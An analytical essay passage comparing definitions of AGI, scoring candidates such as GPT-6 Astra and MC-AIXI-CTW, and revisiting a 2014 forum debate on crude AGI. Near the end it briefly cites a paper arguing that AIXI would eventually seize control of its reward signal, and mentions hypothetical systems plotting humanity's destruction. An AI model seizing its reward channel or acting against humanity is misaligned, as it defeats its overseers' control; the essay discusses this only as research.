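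In *A Definition of AGI* (2025), Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, including Yoshua Bengio and Gary Marcus, define an AGI as an AI that at least equals a well-educated adult in "cognitive versatility and proficiency". They score systems on ten abilities, each worth 10 points, and a total of 100% means AGI. They take the abilities from the Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory, a classification of human abilities that psychologists derived from a century of test results.

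| Ability (out of 10) | GPT-4 (2023) | GPT-5 (2025) |
|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | 8 | 9 |
| Reading and writing | 6 | 10 |
| Mathematics | 4 | 10 |
| On-the-spot reasoning | 0 | 7 |
| Working memory | 2 | 4 |
| Long-term memory storage | 0 | 0 |
| Long-term memory retrieval | 4 | 4 |
| Visual processing | 0 | 4 |
| Auditory processing | 0 | 6 |
| Speed | 3 | 3 |
| Total | 27% | 57% |

Both models score 0 for long-term memory storage, the ability to keep learning from recent experience. One test is whether a system still applies a correction later without a reminder. In *Do we already have AGI?*, Benjamin Todd expected GPT-5.4 to do better than GPT-5, especially on memory, if it ran with suitable software, but he strongly doubted that it would reach 100% in every area.

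The total depends on how one combines the ten scores. Hendrycks and colleagues add them, so a system that could never retain anything new might still reach 90%. If they multiplied the scores, GPT-5's total would be zero, because it scored zero on at least one of the ten. GPT-5 is not an AGI under either method, since that takes full marks on all ten, but the two methods give very different impressions of how close it was.

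Kasirzadeh and Gabriel (2025), in *Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance*, grade only how widely an agent can work. An agent at their level G.4 can operate successfully across the majority of human cognitive task domains, but the definition doesn't specify how well it must perform to count as successful.

### One table, five candidates

The next table applies these definitions, and three from earlier sections, to five candidates. Legg and Hutter score success across all computable environments, Wang requires a system to adapt with insufficient knowledge and resources, and ARC Prize, following Chollet, requires it to learn any human skill as efficiently as a human.

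Since AGI is by definition artificial, the columns for the two people show whether a machine with the same abilities would qualify. An "s" marks a verdict the definition's authors stated, and an "i" marks one inferred from their wording.

| Definition | Exhaustive program search | MC-AIXI-CTW | GPT-6 Astra | Average adult | Leading heart surgeon |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's charter | No (i) | No (i) | Not shown (i) | No (i) | No (i) |
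| Levels of AGI | Below Emerging (i) | Below Emerging (i) | Emerging or higher (i) | General (s), level unclear (i) | General (s), level unclear (i) |
| Minimal AGI | No (i) | No (i) | Unsettled (i) | Yes (i) | Yes (i) |
| Ten-ability score | Near 0% (i) | Near 0% (i) | Unsettled (i); GPT-5 got 57% (s) | Below 100% (i) | Close to 100% (i) |
| Level G.4 | No (i) | No (i) | Probably (i) | Yes (i) | Yes (i) |
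| Legg and Hutter | No line; could score very high (i) | No line; modest score (i) | No line; score unknown (i) | No line; perhaps not very high (s) | No line; much like the average adult (i) |
| Wang | Barely, if at all (i) | To some degree (i) | To some degree (i) | Yes (i) | Yes (i) |
| ARC Prize | No (i) | No (i) | Not claimed (s) | Yes (i) | Yes (i) |

On a real computer, exhaustive search meets none of the definitions in the table that set a threshold for AGI. It does well only under Legg and Hutter's definition, which sets no threshold and ignores the computing time an agent needs, and only when a planner is added, as in AIXItl.

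MC-AIXI-CTW also shows a gap in the grid of levels. The examples of "No AI" are calculators, compilers and services in which people do the work. The next level, "Emerging AGI", starts at the ability of an unskilled person, so a program that learns but does worse than that at almost everything has no place among the general systems. Most programs that people mean by "crude AGI" fall into this gap. They are far less capable than "Emerging AGI" requires, even though the name seems to fit them.

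### Where one choice reverses a verdict

Whether exhaustive search qualifies as AGI under these definitions depends on how much computing time it is allowed. With unlimited time and someone to check its answers, the search would eventually find a program that passes any given task, if one exists. It might then qualify as a minimal AGI, or even a Superhuman one. Most of the definitions set no limit on computing time, presumably because nobody considered candidates that might need 40,000 years.

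Morris and colleagues also want a definition to cover what a system could do, whether or not anyone has put it to use. They wanted to set aside legal and social obstacles to using a system, and they still require somebody to demonstrate that it can do the tasks. This counts against a defender of crude AGI who takes "could do" to include a search that would succeed eventually.

The score of Hendrycks and colleagues would exclude the search on any budget, because 10 of its 100 points are for speed. It would also exclude a machine copy of the woman whose brain runs a million times too slowly. She would lose most or all of those 10 points and could not reach 100%, although she has lost none of her knowledge or ability to reason. Anyone who thinks she is still generally intelligent has to treat speed as a requirement for a useful AGI, not for general intelligence.

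Whether MC-AIXI-CTW counts as AGI depends on which tasks the definition lists. The system would do at least as well as most people on a list of Kuhn poker, tic-tac-toe and a few small mazes, but it would fail if the list also included reading a bus timetable or following a conversation.

The results in the two human columns depend on the comparison group. An average adult can't outperform professionals at most jobs, and the surgeon can do so in only one profession. If the charter's "humans" were people picked at random, with no training in the job, the surgeon would still fail, but an AI with wide knowledge would do much better. Todd rejects that comparison because employers hire people who specialise in the work, rather than people at random.

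Whether an AI system counts as AGI under OpenAI's charter also depends on whether the definition includes physical work. If it does, a system without a robot body can't replace nurses, cooks or builders, however capable it is. Morris and colleagues suggest that OpenAI didn't mean to include physical work, since it had shut down its robotics division in 2021. This is weak evidence, because a company can leave a field without changing its definition of AGI.

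GPT-6 Astra's classification depends heavily on the share of tasks it must pass. Morris and colleagues say that a Competent AGI must match the median skilled adult on "most" cognitive tasks, but they later say that the required share will probably be very high, though less than 100%. If Astra met this standard on 80 of 100 well-chosen tasks, it would be a Competent AGI with a pass mark of 51 but only an Emerging AGI with a pass mark of 90. They deliberately leave the number open, and they also leave the list of tasks open because they want testers to keep adding new ones.

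A system's classification also depends on whether the definition uses skill or learning, and on how testers measure learning. For example, on ARC-AGI-3, Astra with OpenAI's memory features was more efficient than people in actions but less efficient in cost.

Aguilera Briones applied six positions on AGI to the claim that current systems are AGI because they outperform a well-educated adult on many cognitive tasks. Using evidence from 2024 and 2025, he found that the claim held only under definitions based on task performance, not under those based on levels, psychological tests or learning. Under the economic definition, the claim could not be decided without evidence that AI was replacing workers. The sixth position is that yes-or-no verdicts are inappropriate. He points out that the performance definition is easy to satisfy because the person making the claim can choose the tasks.

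Averages can mislead as well. Dhar, Oldenburg and Søgaard (2025), in *On the Measure of a Model*, note that two systems can have the same average score when one fails only trivial tasks and the other fails only the hardest. They therefore also look at how a system's successes spread out along a scale of difficulty. Their measure of generality is

Γ = 1 / S

where S is that spread. A system gets a high score if it succeeds on easy tasks and then fails cleanly beyond some point. Unfortunately, this rewards weakness. If a system solves every task up to difficulty H and none beyond it, S² works out as H³/12. Raising H from 1 to 4 then makes S eight times as large and cuts the generality score to an eighth. By this measure, a program that can do only the easiest tasks is more general than one that can do those and much harder ones.

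### The claims made for GPT-6 Astra

Well before Astra, in 2023, Blaise Agüera y Arcas and Peter Norvig argued that models such as GPT-4 were already AGIs because generality is the key property, and these models could discuss a wide range of topics in many languages and learn tasks from a few examples. Morris and colleagues replied that breadth isn't enough if a model doesn't perform well, for example if it can attempt mathematics but often gets it wrong.

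Agüera y Arcas and Norvig had a better case than the defender of exhaustive search because the models they cited did useful work in many areas, whereas a brute-force learner would be general only if it had more time. Morris and colleagues disputed the label more than the facts, and their own label, "Emerging AGI", still contains the word AGI.

Jensen Huang, who runs the chipmaker Nvidia, used a much narrower test when he told the podcaster Lex Fridman in March 2026 that AGI had been achieved (Kahn, 2026, *Nvidia’s Jensen Huang says ‘We’ve achieved AGI.’*). According to R&D World, his working definition was an AI agent that creates a briefly popular app worth a billion dollars. He added that 100,000 such agents had no chance of building Nvidia. Mustafa Suleyman proposed a similar test, in which an AI has to turn $100,000 into $1 million within several months. Such tests are easy to check,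 but they measure only one kind of success, and a system could pass them through luck or skill in a single market.

OpenAI presented GPT-6 Astra on 3 September. The company's president, Greg Brockman, told journalists it was "not unreasonable to feel that we are now in the AGI era", Information Age reports. He thought that in a few years people would date the creation of AGI to about this time, and perhaps to this model. He particularly stressed Astra's ability to operate a computer, which he said it often does faster than a person. His claim is hedged, and he didn't say that Astra outperforms humans at most economically valuable work, the standard for AGI in OpenAI's charter.

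Huang was less cautious, writing on X on 6 September that "AGI has arrived". The Next Web's *Jensen Huang says AGI has arrived, and 400,000 more GPUs are coming* (2026) notes that OpenAI's chief scientist called the same day for extreme caution and voluntary slowdowns. Huang's post also promoted the Nvidia chips that OpenAI had used to train the model. According to TechRadar's *Jensen Huang once again declares that ‘AGI has arrived’*, he had recently said the term AGI was effectively meaningless.

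Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and long-standing critic of the AI industry, answered within hours that Huang had given "no evidence and no definitions". He also asked whether Huang had a financial incentive (Fortune, 2026). Huang does have one, since Nvidia sells the chips, but that doesn't make his claim false. The missing definition is the more serious fault, because nobody can check the claim without one. According to Expansión, Marcus also thought Astra fell short of the conventional definitions, since progress in programming and a few other areas is not evidence of general ability.

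The advisory firm Forrester took the opposite side in *AGI Has Arrived, But It's Just Barely Competent*, which agrees that Huang's post sounded more like marketing than measurement but accuses Marcus of changing his standard for AGI. He had helped write the ten-ability definition, yet now referred to ten requirements from a bet of his, several of which looked more like tests of superintelligence. If Marcus did change standards, the criticism of him is fair, but it doesn't show that Astra meets the earlier standard, which requires a score of 100%.

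Other critics expected Astra to fail at simple things. Toby Walsh, chief scientist of the University of New South Wales's AI institute, told Information Age he was confident that people would find "trivial things that an eight-year-old can do that Astra fails at". He is probably right, but how much such a failure matters depends on the definition of AGI. By Legg's test, a system that can't do even one typical task is not a minimal AGI. Morris and colleagues allow some failures, so one trivial mistake would not stop a system from being a Competent AGI, but many would.

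Johnson goes further than Walsh. She doesn't believe that Astra is an AGI, because no definition is stable enough to support the judgement. This is more pessimistic than the evidence requires, since several of the definitions in the table are clear enough to exclude a brute-force search or include an average adult, and a definition can be useful even if it leaves some cases open. But nobody can tell from the word "AGI" alone whether Astra qualifies.

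Sam Altman, who runs OpenAI, recently called AGI a "very poorly defined" and irrelevant marketing term. According to Scientific American, he had already said in 2024 that he no longer thought of AGI as a moment in time, and that two people would probably not agree on the month or even the year it arrived.

### Definitions that most people would fail

People are the standard example of general intelligence, so it seems wrong for a definition to exclude most of them. Legg's definition of full AGI does so openly, because it requires producing a new scientific theory or a symphony, which few people ever do. Requiring an AGI to do "anything a human can do" excludes people by accident. Nobody has the abilities of Einstein, Mozart and a leading surgeon at once, yet the requirement covers all of them, even though it sounds like an ordinary human standard.

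Even a standard set at the median can exclude nearly everyone. By definition, about half of skilled people are at or above the median in any one task. Suppose there are ten tasks, everyone has practised all of them, and skill at one is unrelated to skill at another. Only about 1 person in 93 would reach the median in at least nine. Real abilities tend to be correlated, so the real proportion would be higher, but most people would still fail. A system that was Competent at 90% of human tasks would therefore be well above the average person.

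Hendrycks and colleagues try to avoid the problem by including only abilities that well-educated people frequently have and rejecting a superhuman standard that combines everyone's knowledge. But an individual can still lack a common ability. A deaf professor would lose most or all of the points for auditory processing and could score little more than 90%. Nobody would conclude that she lacks general intelligence, and Hendrycks and colleagues don't say so. Their definition is a standard for machines and doesn't work as a definition of general intelligence in people.

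A higher standard makes sense for machines because people specialise and an economy combines their skills, whereas a company could run copies of a single AI system in every job. To know whether that system could replace most workers, we have to consider more abilities than any one worker has. Todd gives a similar reason for setting the threshold at the level of skilled people. He expects an AI with a narrower range than people to remain a tool, and one that could do almost everything they do to be more like an addition to the workforce.

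This justifies naming such a system, but it doesn't show that a weaker system lacks general intelligence, just as a minimum voting age doesn't show that younger people have no political opinions. Separate names for each level would avoid the confusion. *Keep the Future Human* (2023), for example, distinguishes "weak" AGI, which performs tasks at the average human level, from "partial" AGI, which performs most tasks at expert level. Its "full" AGI performs roughly all human intellectual tasks at expert level or better, without help, and learns efficiently.

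### Definitions that hide what is missing

Todd accepts that a loose definition, which counts current models as AGI, would emphasise how much more general they are than earlier AI. But he thinks it would also lead people to expect too little. If AGI is already here and life is much the same, they may conclude that AGI was never very important, and fail to prepare for systems that can do nearly everything a person can.

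The label also hides particular weaknesses. Writing before Astra's release, Todd said that leading models were superhuman at reading and recalling text but worse than almost all people at several other things:

- managing a project that lasts more than a couple of days, such as getting a contractor to decorate a bathroom
- finding their way around simple websites
- dealing with people who are trying to cheat them
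- learning from more than about a week of experience
- judging how confident to be in a statement

Some of this list may be out of date, since OpenAI reports large improvements in the use of computers and websites. But progress on one item is little evidence of progress on the others, and a single word can't show which items remain. Morris and colleagues share this concern and recommend that developers report the mix of levels at which a model performs, not only its overall level.

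Todd's objection applies much more strongly to a brute-force learner. Someone who hears that a program is "a crude AGI" will probably imagine a slow or clumsy version of a person, rather than a program that could run for longer than the age of the universe without learning to read.

Policymakers may not need the AGI label. *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025) argues that AI abilities are too uneven for there to be a clear point at which AI becomes AGI, and recommends basing decisions on three specific abilities: sophisticated cyberattacks, expert-level virology and fully autonomous AI research. A system could threaten national security in one of these ways and still not count as an AGI because it can't fold clothes or drive a car. This is sensible advice for regulators, but it doesn't define general intelligence.

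### A contract that depended on the answer

For several years, a good deal of money depended on how OpenAI and Microsoft defined AGI. When Microsoft invested in OpenAI in 2019, OpenAI announced that it would license some of its "pre-AGI technologies", with Microsoft as its preferred partner for selling them. OpenAI later said on its website that its board would decide when it had attained AGI, using the definition in its charter, and that Microsoft's licences and other commercial terms would not cover such a system.

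Aguilera Briones recommends asking of any definition who wrote it, who benefits from the verdict, who certifies it, who can check it and who can change it. OpenAI wrote the definition in its charter, could gain by declaring AGI, and controlled the declaration through its board. The definition also leaves much to judgement because it doesn't specify which humans it means, how much work counts as "most", or how to measure economic value.

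OpenAI and Microsoft changed their arrangement in October 2025. Their joint announcement said that an independent panel of experts would have to verify any declaration of AGI by OpenAI. OpenAI would share revenue with Microsoft until the panel verified AGI. Microsoft would keep its rights to OpenAI's models and products until 2032, including models developed after AGI. Its rights to OpenAI's confidential research methods would end in 2030, or earlier if the panel verified AGI.

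The panel took the final decision away from the company that stood to gain from it. But the announcement set no pass mark, so the experts would have had to decide which tasks to test and whose performance to use as the comparison. Different panels could have reached different verdicts on the same model even if they agreed about what it could do.

In April 2026 OpenAI and Microsoft announced another change to their agreement. OpenAI's payments to Microsoft would continue until 2030, subject to a total limit, regardless of OpenAI's technological progress, so under the published terms they no longer depended on whether anyone had built an AGI. Microsoft would keep a licence to OpenAI's models and products until 2032.

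## Whether calling a program a crude AGI shows that the rest is engineering

The people who argued in 2014 that a crude AGI already existed used the term to support a forecast. They reasoned that if a slow, weak AGI is already here, only engineering separates us from a powerful one. OpenAI and Microsoft, by contrast, had tied payments to AGI and could use a date and a payment limit instead.

In April 2014, Stuart Armstrong, then a researcher at Oxford, published a forum post warning that a machine searching every possible future for attractive ones might find some that only look attractive. In the comments, some readers doubted that anyone could build an AI powerful enough to worry about. One commenter answered that an "inefficient but functional subhuman AGI" was already available to download. The commenter meant MC-AIXI-CTW, a program that had learned nine small problems, and said that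 a planet's worth of computing power would make it superhuman.

### More computers or more research

The claim about computing power is almost certainly false for this program. Suppose a planet's worth means ten billion ordinary computers. If each cycle can turn out in four ways, ten billion times as much computing lets an exhaustive planner look only about 17 cycles further ahead, because 4¹⁷ is about 17 billion. The program's predictions would improve even less, because it would have no more experience to learn from and its hypothesis class would still leave out the pattern of the bell with lengthening silences.

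The defender also claimed, more modestly, that existing versions of AIXI would not simply grow into superintelligences, but that the theory behind them would very probably lead to powerful software. The defender expected it to be years or decades before a program could write an essay, because researchers first had to find learners that could pick out fairly precise hypotheses from huge sets of programs.

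A critic then asked whether this meant giving AIXI more resources or forgetting about AIXI and inventing something better. If researchers have to invent something better, MC-AIXI-CTW is not the starting point, and calling it an AGI doesn't show how much work is left. The defender's case therefore depends on the theory rather than on the downloadable program.

### The theory as a starting point

AIXI replaces the vague goal of building a general intelligence with two more exact tasks: predicting what will happen after each possible action, then choosing the action with the best expected result. Another commenter on the defender's side thought this made progress more likely, because researchers can measure how well a program predicts.

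Researchers can measure how well a program predicts text by how small it can make a file. A program that gave the next character a probability of ½ needs one bit to store it, and a program that gave it 1/16 needs four, so better predictions make smaller files. In 2006 Hutter started a contest to compress 100 million characters of Wikipedia. By 2017 the best entry had reduced the compressed size from about 18.3 million bytes to 15.3 million. That reduction of about a sixth is easy to verify, but it doesn't measure how much closer the programs came to general intelligence.

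The defender compared AIXI to early quantum theory, which explained why light knocks electrons out of metal and led to everyday technology in less than a century. The comparison is too generous to AIXI, because early quantum theory made predictions that experimenters could check. Einstein's 1905 explanation implied that an electron leaves with at most the energy of one particle of light, minus a fixed amount that depends on the metal. For sodium that amount is about 2.3 electronvolts, so violet light, at 3.1, should release electrons with up to 0.8 electronvolts, while red light, at 1.8, should release none, however bright it is. AIXI's theorems don't predict how well any practical program will do, and one critic complained that the defender's claims had no empirical content.

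Alan Turing's universal machine is a fairer comparison. He described it in 1936, about a decade before engineers completed the first general-purpose electronic computers. His paper defined computation precisely without explaining how to build a fast machine. A definition can be a scientific advance, but it doesn't show how hard the remaining work will be.

The division into prediction and planning also leaves out exploration, and AIXI explores too little. *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality* gives optimism as one remedy, where the agent acts as if the world were one of the more rewarding ones that still fit the evidence. *Asymptotically Unambitious Artificial General Intelligence*, a 2020 conference paper, argues that AIXI can't be made to solve arbitrary tasks because it would eventually seize control of its reward signal.

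That paper uses words as the defender did, describing an algorithm that makes an agent generally intelligent as "well-defined but intractable". The usage is therefore respectable among researchers in this tradition. But the paper also treats "tractable general intelligence" as something yet to be developed, and expresses only a hope that its safety features will carry over.

Another critic denied that AIXI was much of an advance. The critic argued that programmers had long known the ideal was to find the best of all possible settings, and had worked on finding good ones without trying them all. In the critic's view, AIXI's designers got credit for writing out the exhaustive search that everyone else had avoided. That criticism is a little unfair, since AIXI also specifies how one agent should act in any computable environment. A more sympathetic commenter credited it with this, but thought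 the downloadable version was useless in practice.

### Efficiency and the missing part

One critic said that efficiency is a crucial part of intelligence, because with unlimited computing power anyone could instantly search every possible solution. Wang's definition also includes efficiency, although the example of the woman whose brain runs a million times too slowly makes a simple speed requirement hard to accept. Even if the critic is right, that would not refute the forecast, because its defender could stop calling the program "AGI" and still say that a slow method exists and that researchers will find a fast one.

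The same critic had a better argument against the forecast. Understanding evolution doesn't make synthetic biology an efficient approximation of it. When geneticists put the gene for human insulin into bacteria in 1978, they used their knowledge of genes rather than speeding up natural selection. An efficient AI might likewise have little in common with the inefficient one, even if the same theory describes both.

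In another reply, a critic argued that "X is really Y plus the difference between X and Y" is true of any two things. A rowing boat is an aircraft carrier apart from the differences, but those differences account for nearly all the work of building the carrier. The critic accepted dividing a problem into parts, as long as no part was the whole problem again.

The commenters disagreed about whether AIXI divides the problem usefully, which is partly a question of fact. One critic thought that running AIXI on a planet's worth of computers would require a mathematics package to simplify its calculations, and that this package would have to be far cleverer than people before the AI was even as clever as a chimpanzee. It would have to read books, for example, and use any theorem it found in them. If the critic was right, AIXI had only moved the whole problem into the package. The defender replied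 that the package only had to use computing time and data efficiently.

### A loop that raises the dead

A critic parodied the defender's reasoning with a program to resurrect everyone who has ever died. It would go through a list of all possible brains, described as computer programs, and run each one for long enough. Every dead person's brain is somewhere on the list, so by the defender's reasoning, resurrection would be only a matter of engineering.

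The defender answered that resurrection is impossible because we don't know what information we would have needed to preserve. This is a good answer to the parody as it stands, since the loop produces the right brain but has no test for identifying it. The earlier count of visual tasks gave a generous estimate of 3.2 × 10¹⁵ bits for a brain's storage. A gigabyte of a dead person's letters, photographs and recordings would supply at most about 0.00025% of that, so vast numbers of different brains would fit the records equally well. A learner, by contrast, keeps receiving new data and can discard any hypothesis that makes a wrong prediction.

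But the critic could easily fix the parody. Chemists often put the number of possible small drug-like molecules at around 10⁶⁰. A program could propose them one by one and stop when a clinical trial shows that one cures Alzheimer's disease. Nobody would call this program a crude cure and say the rest is engineering, even though it has an excellent way to check for success. The check makes the problem well defined, but it doesn't mean the problem is nearly solved.

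A check helps much more if it can show which of two wrong answers is closer to correct. Neural network training depends on this information, but exhaustive search ignores it and tests only whether each candidate is right.

### Whether an AGI can be very bad at everything

The most direct reply was that there are no terrible AGIs, "only things that aren't AGI". The critic added that researchers had been promising to scale up feeble general systems since the field began and had never succeeded. This was a fair reading of the record in 2014. In the late 1950s, for instance, Newell, Simon and their colleague Cliff Shaw built the General Problem Solver, a program that could do logic proofs and small puzzles. Much larger problems had too many possibilities for it to search.

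The reply is too strict as a rule about how to use words. Thomas Newcomen's engine of 1712 was still a steam engine even though it wasted about 99% of the energy in its coal. But it did pump water out of mines, and its owners found it worth the fuel. "Crude" suits a machine that does its job badly, whereas an exhaustive program search doesn't do the job at all on any computer we could build.

Refusing to call a system an AGI can also mislead. A commenter in the later discussion *Why do you define "AGI" through its internals* separates actual AGI from "AGI-approximants", which the theory of ideal agents describes only in some circumstances. Such a system might behave coherently for a thousand years, long enough to plot humanity's destruction, but not for a hundred thousand. By this standard it isn't an AGI, although it would be far more capable and dangerous than MC-AIXI-CTW.

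### Chess and Go

Chess can test the defender's inference, because researchers had an exhaustive method long before they had a strong program. In a 1950 paper on programming a computer to play chess, the mathematician Claude Shannon explained that a machine could in principle play perfectly by following every line of play to its end and working backwards. He estimated that a typical game allows about 10¹²⁰ lines. At a million lines a second, choosing the first move would take more than 10¹⁰⁶ years.

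Shannon's account showed that perfect chess is a definite calculation, but not how to play even a decent game. He therefore proposed a practical method. The machine would look a few moves ahead and score the resulting positions, with 9 points for a queen, 5 for a rook and so on, plus adjustments for things like weak pawns.

Later programmers improved on this plan with methods such as alpha-beta pruning, which stops examining a move once some reply shows it is worse than an alternative. With 30 legal moves per turn, looking eight turns ahead means scoring 656 billion positions. Pruning can reduce this to about 1.6 million if the program examines the best moves first, and it always gives the same answer as the full search to that depth. In 1997 Deep Blue, which examined about 200 million positions a second, beat the world champion, Garry Kasparov.

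Chess fit the defender's pattern. Programmers started from exhaustive search and improved it for 47 years, until it could beat the best players. In principle, Shannon's method works equally well for Go, but the same approach failed there. A game of Go lasts about 150 turns, with about 250 legal moves at each, which gives some 10³⁶⁰ lines of play. Nobody found a simple way to score positions. In March 2014, weeks before the forum argument, one of the best Go programs needed a four-stone head start to beat a leading professional.

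Two years later Google DeepMind's AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol, one of the strongest players in the world, without a head start. It used neural networks to suggest moves and judge positions, and sampled continuations at random instead of searching them all. A programmer in 1950 could have written the exhaustive loop for both games, and the loops would have looked almost identical. Comparing them would not have revealed that faster searching would be enough to win one game, while the other would need a program that learned to judge positions.

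### What happened after 2014

The defenders were largely right that prediction would be important. Modern language models begin their training by predicting the next piece of text, and this also teaches them grammar, facts and some reasoning. OpenAI's GPT-3 could write passable essays in 2020, six years after one defender's forecast of years to decades. That range was so wide that the forecast was likely to be right, but many people at the time would have expected a program to need more than prediction.

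The defender was also closer to the truth about the mathematics package. The procedure that trains a language model is simple and involves no understanding. The trained model can use a theorem in its prompt because it was trained on a great many books.

Language models are much harder to trace back to AIXI. In 1951, before Solomonoff published his theory, Shannon measured how well people could guess the next letter of English text, and speech recognition engineers used word prediction in the 1970s. Google researchers designed the transformer in 2017 for translation. A language model doesn't work through a list of programs in order of length, and its designers didn't develop it by speeding up a program that did.

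AlphaGo and MC-AIXI-CTW both plan by sampling possible futures, and David Silver, who led the AlphaGo project, had co-written the MC-AIXI-CTW paper. But that planning method came from research on games and decision-making. Shane Legg, a co-founder of DeepMind, had studied under Hutter, so AIXI probably influenced the company's ambitions more than its methods.

One of the sceptics had said that anyone looking for a program to panic about should choose TD-Gammon, which was already 22 years old. The commenter meant to show how little had come of such programs, but TD-Gammon was a better ancestor for today's AI and part of one of the more important lines of research. Gerald Tesauro of IBM had trained its neural network to play backgammon by having it play against itself. AlphaGo also improved by playing against itself, and developers now use related methods to train language models on problems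 with checkable answers.

The defender had also hoped that researchers would discover the "fuel efficiency" of AI, meaning how performance depends on computing and data. In 2020 Jared Kaplan and his colleagues at OpenAI found something like this for language models: prediction error fell by about 11% with each tenfold increase in computing. At that rate, halving the error takes about a million times as much computing. Like Levin search, language models gain little from each increase, but they were already useful at a size that companies could afford. Kaplan's team found the relationship by training many networks and measuring the results, without using AIXI's theorems.

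In 2014 the strictest critic could fairly say that weak general systems had never scaled up. Some have since, though none of them were versions of MC-AIXI-CTW. Whether "only engineering" produced them depends on whether inventing the transformer counts as engineering, and the commenters never agreed on what "engineering" meant either.

### Banning the word

In "Verbal Disputes" (2011), the philosopher David Chalmers offers a way to find out how much of an argument like this concerns facts. A dispute is verbal, roughly, if it arises entirely because people mean different things by a word. Chalmers uses an example from William James, in which a man walks round a tree while a squirrel on the trunk keeps moving so that the tree is always between them. The man goes round the squirrel if "round" means passing to its north, east, south and west, but not if it means passing in front of it, beside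 it and behind it. Once people separate these meanings, they have nothing left to argue about in the squirrel case.

Chalmers's test is to ban the disputed word and see whether the two sides still disagree about something that was part of the original dispute. If they don't, the dispute was probably verbal. In this case we should ban "intelligence" and "engineering" as well as "AGI", or the two sides will have the same argument using those words.

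People often argue about AI in this way. Under *Don't expect AGI anytime soon*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, a reader worried that the author was having a semantic debate while the FTX Future Fund, a grant-making body, wanted a substantive one. The author replied that there was nothing insubstantial about semantics, but also made two claims that don't need the word "AGI" and that readers could look for evidence on: that current AI didn't build models that could support the full range of human planning and creativity, and that this had little to do with when AI would be able to destroy us.

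When we ban the three words, the sentence "MC-AIXI-CTW is a crude AGI" leaves hardly anything behind. Both sides knew that the program could learn several small games with no change to its method, and both knew that it was too slow and weak to be useful. The forecast leaves more:

| Claim without the banned words | Defenders in 2014 | Critics in 2014 | Evidence since |
|---|---|---|---|
| With enough computers, MC-AIXI-CTW would outperform people at most tasks | One said yes | No | Almost certainly false, since it cannot learn some simple patterns |
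| Better general predictors will lead to programs that write essays and solve unfamiliar problems | Yes | Doubtful | Largely true, with help from other training methods |
| Those predictors will come from work on AIXI | Probably | No | Mostly false |
| The software that does the learning must itself be very clever | No | Yes | False for language models |
| Theorems about AIXI show how capable programs will behave | Yes | Doubtful | Unsettled |

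The last claim mattered most to the commenters. The defender thought AIXI was dangerous by design, because it maximises reward and nothing in its equations represents peace, freedom or happiness. A critic asked why anyone should base decisions about practical AI on an agent that no computer can run. Calling MC-AIXI-CTW an AGI does not answer that question, although it seemed to make whatever is true of AGIs true of that program and its successors. The theorems apply to a system only if it chooses its actions in the way they assume, and researchers have to establish that separately for each system.
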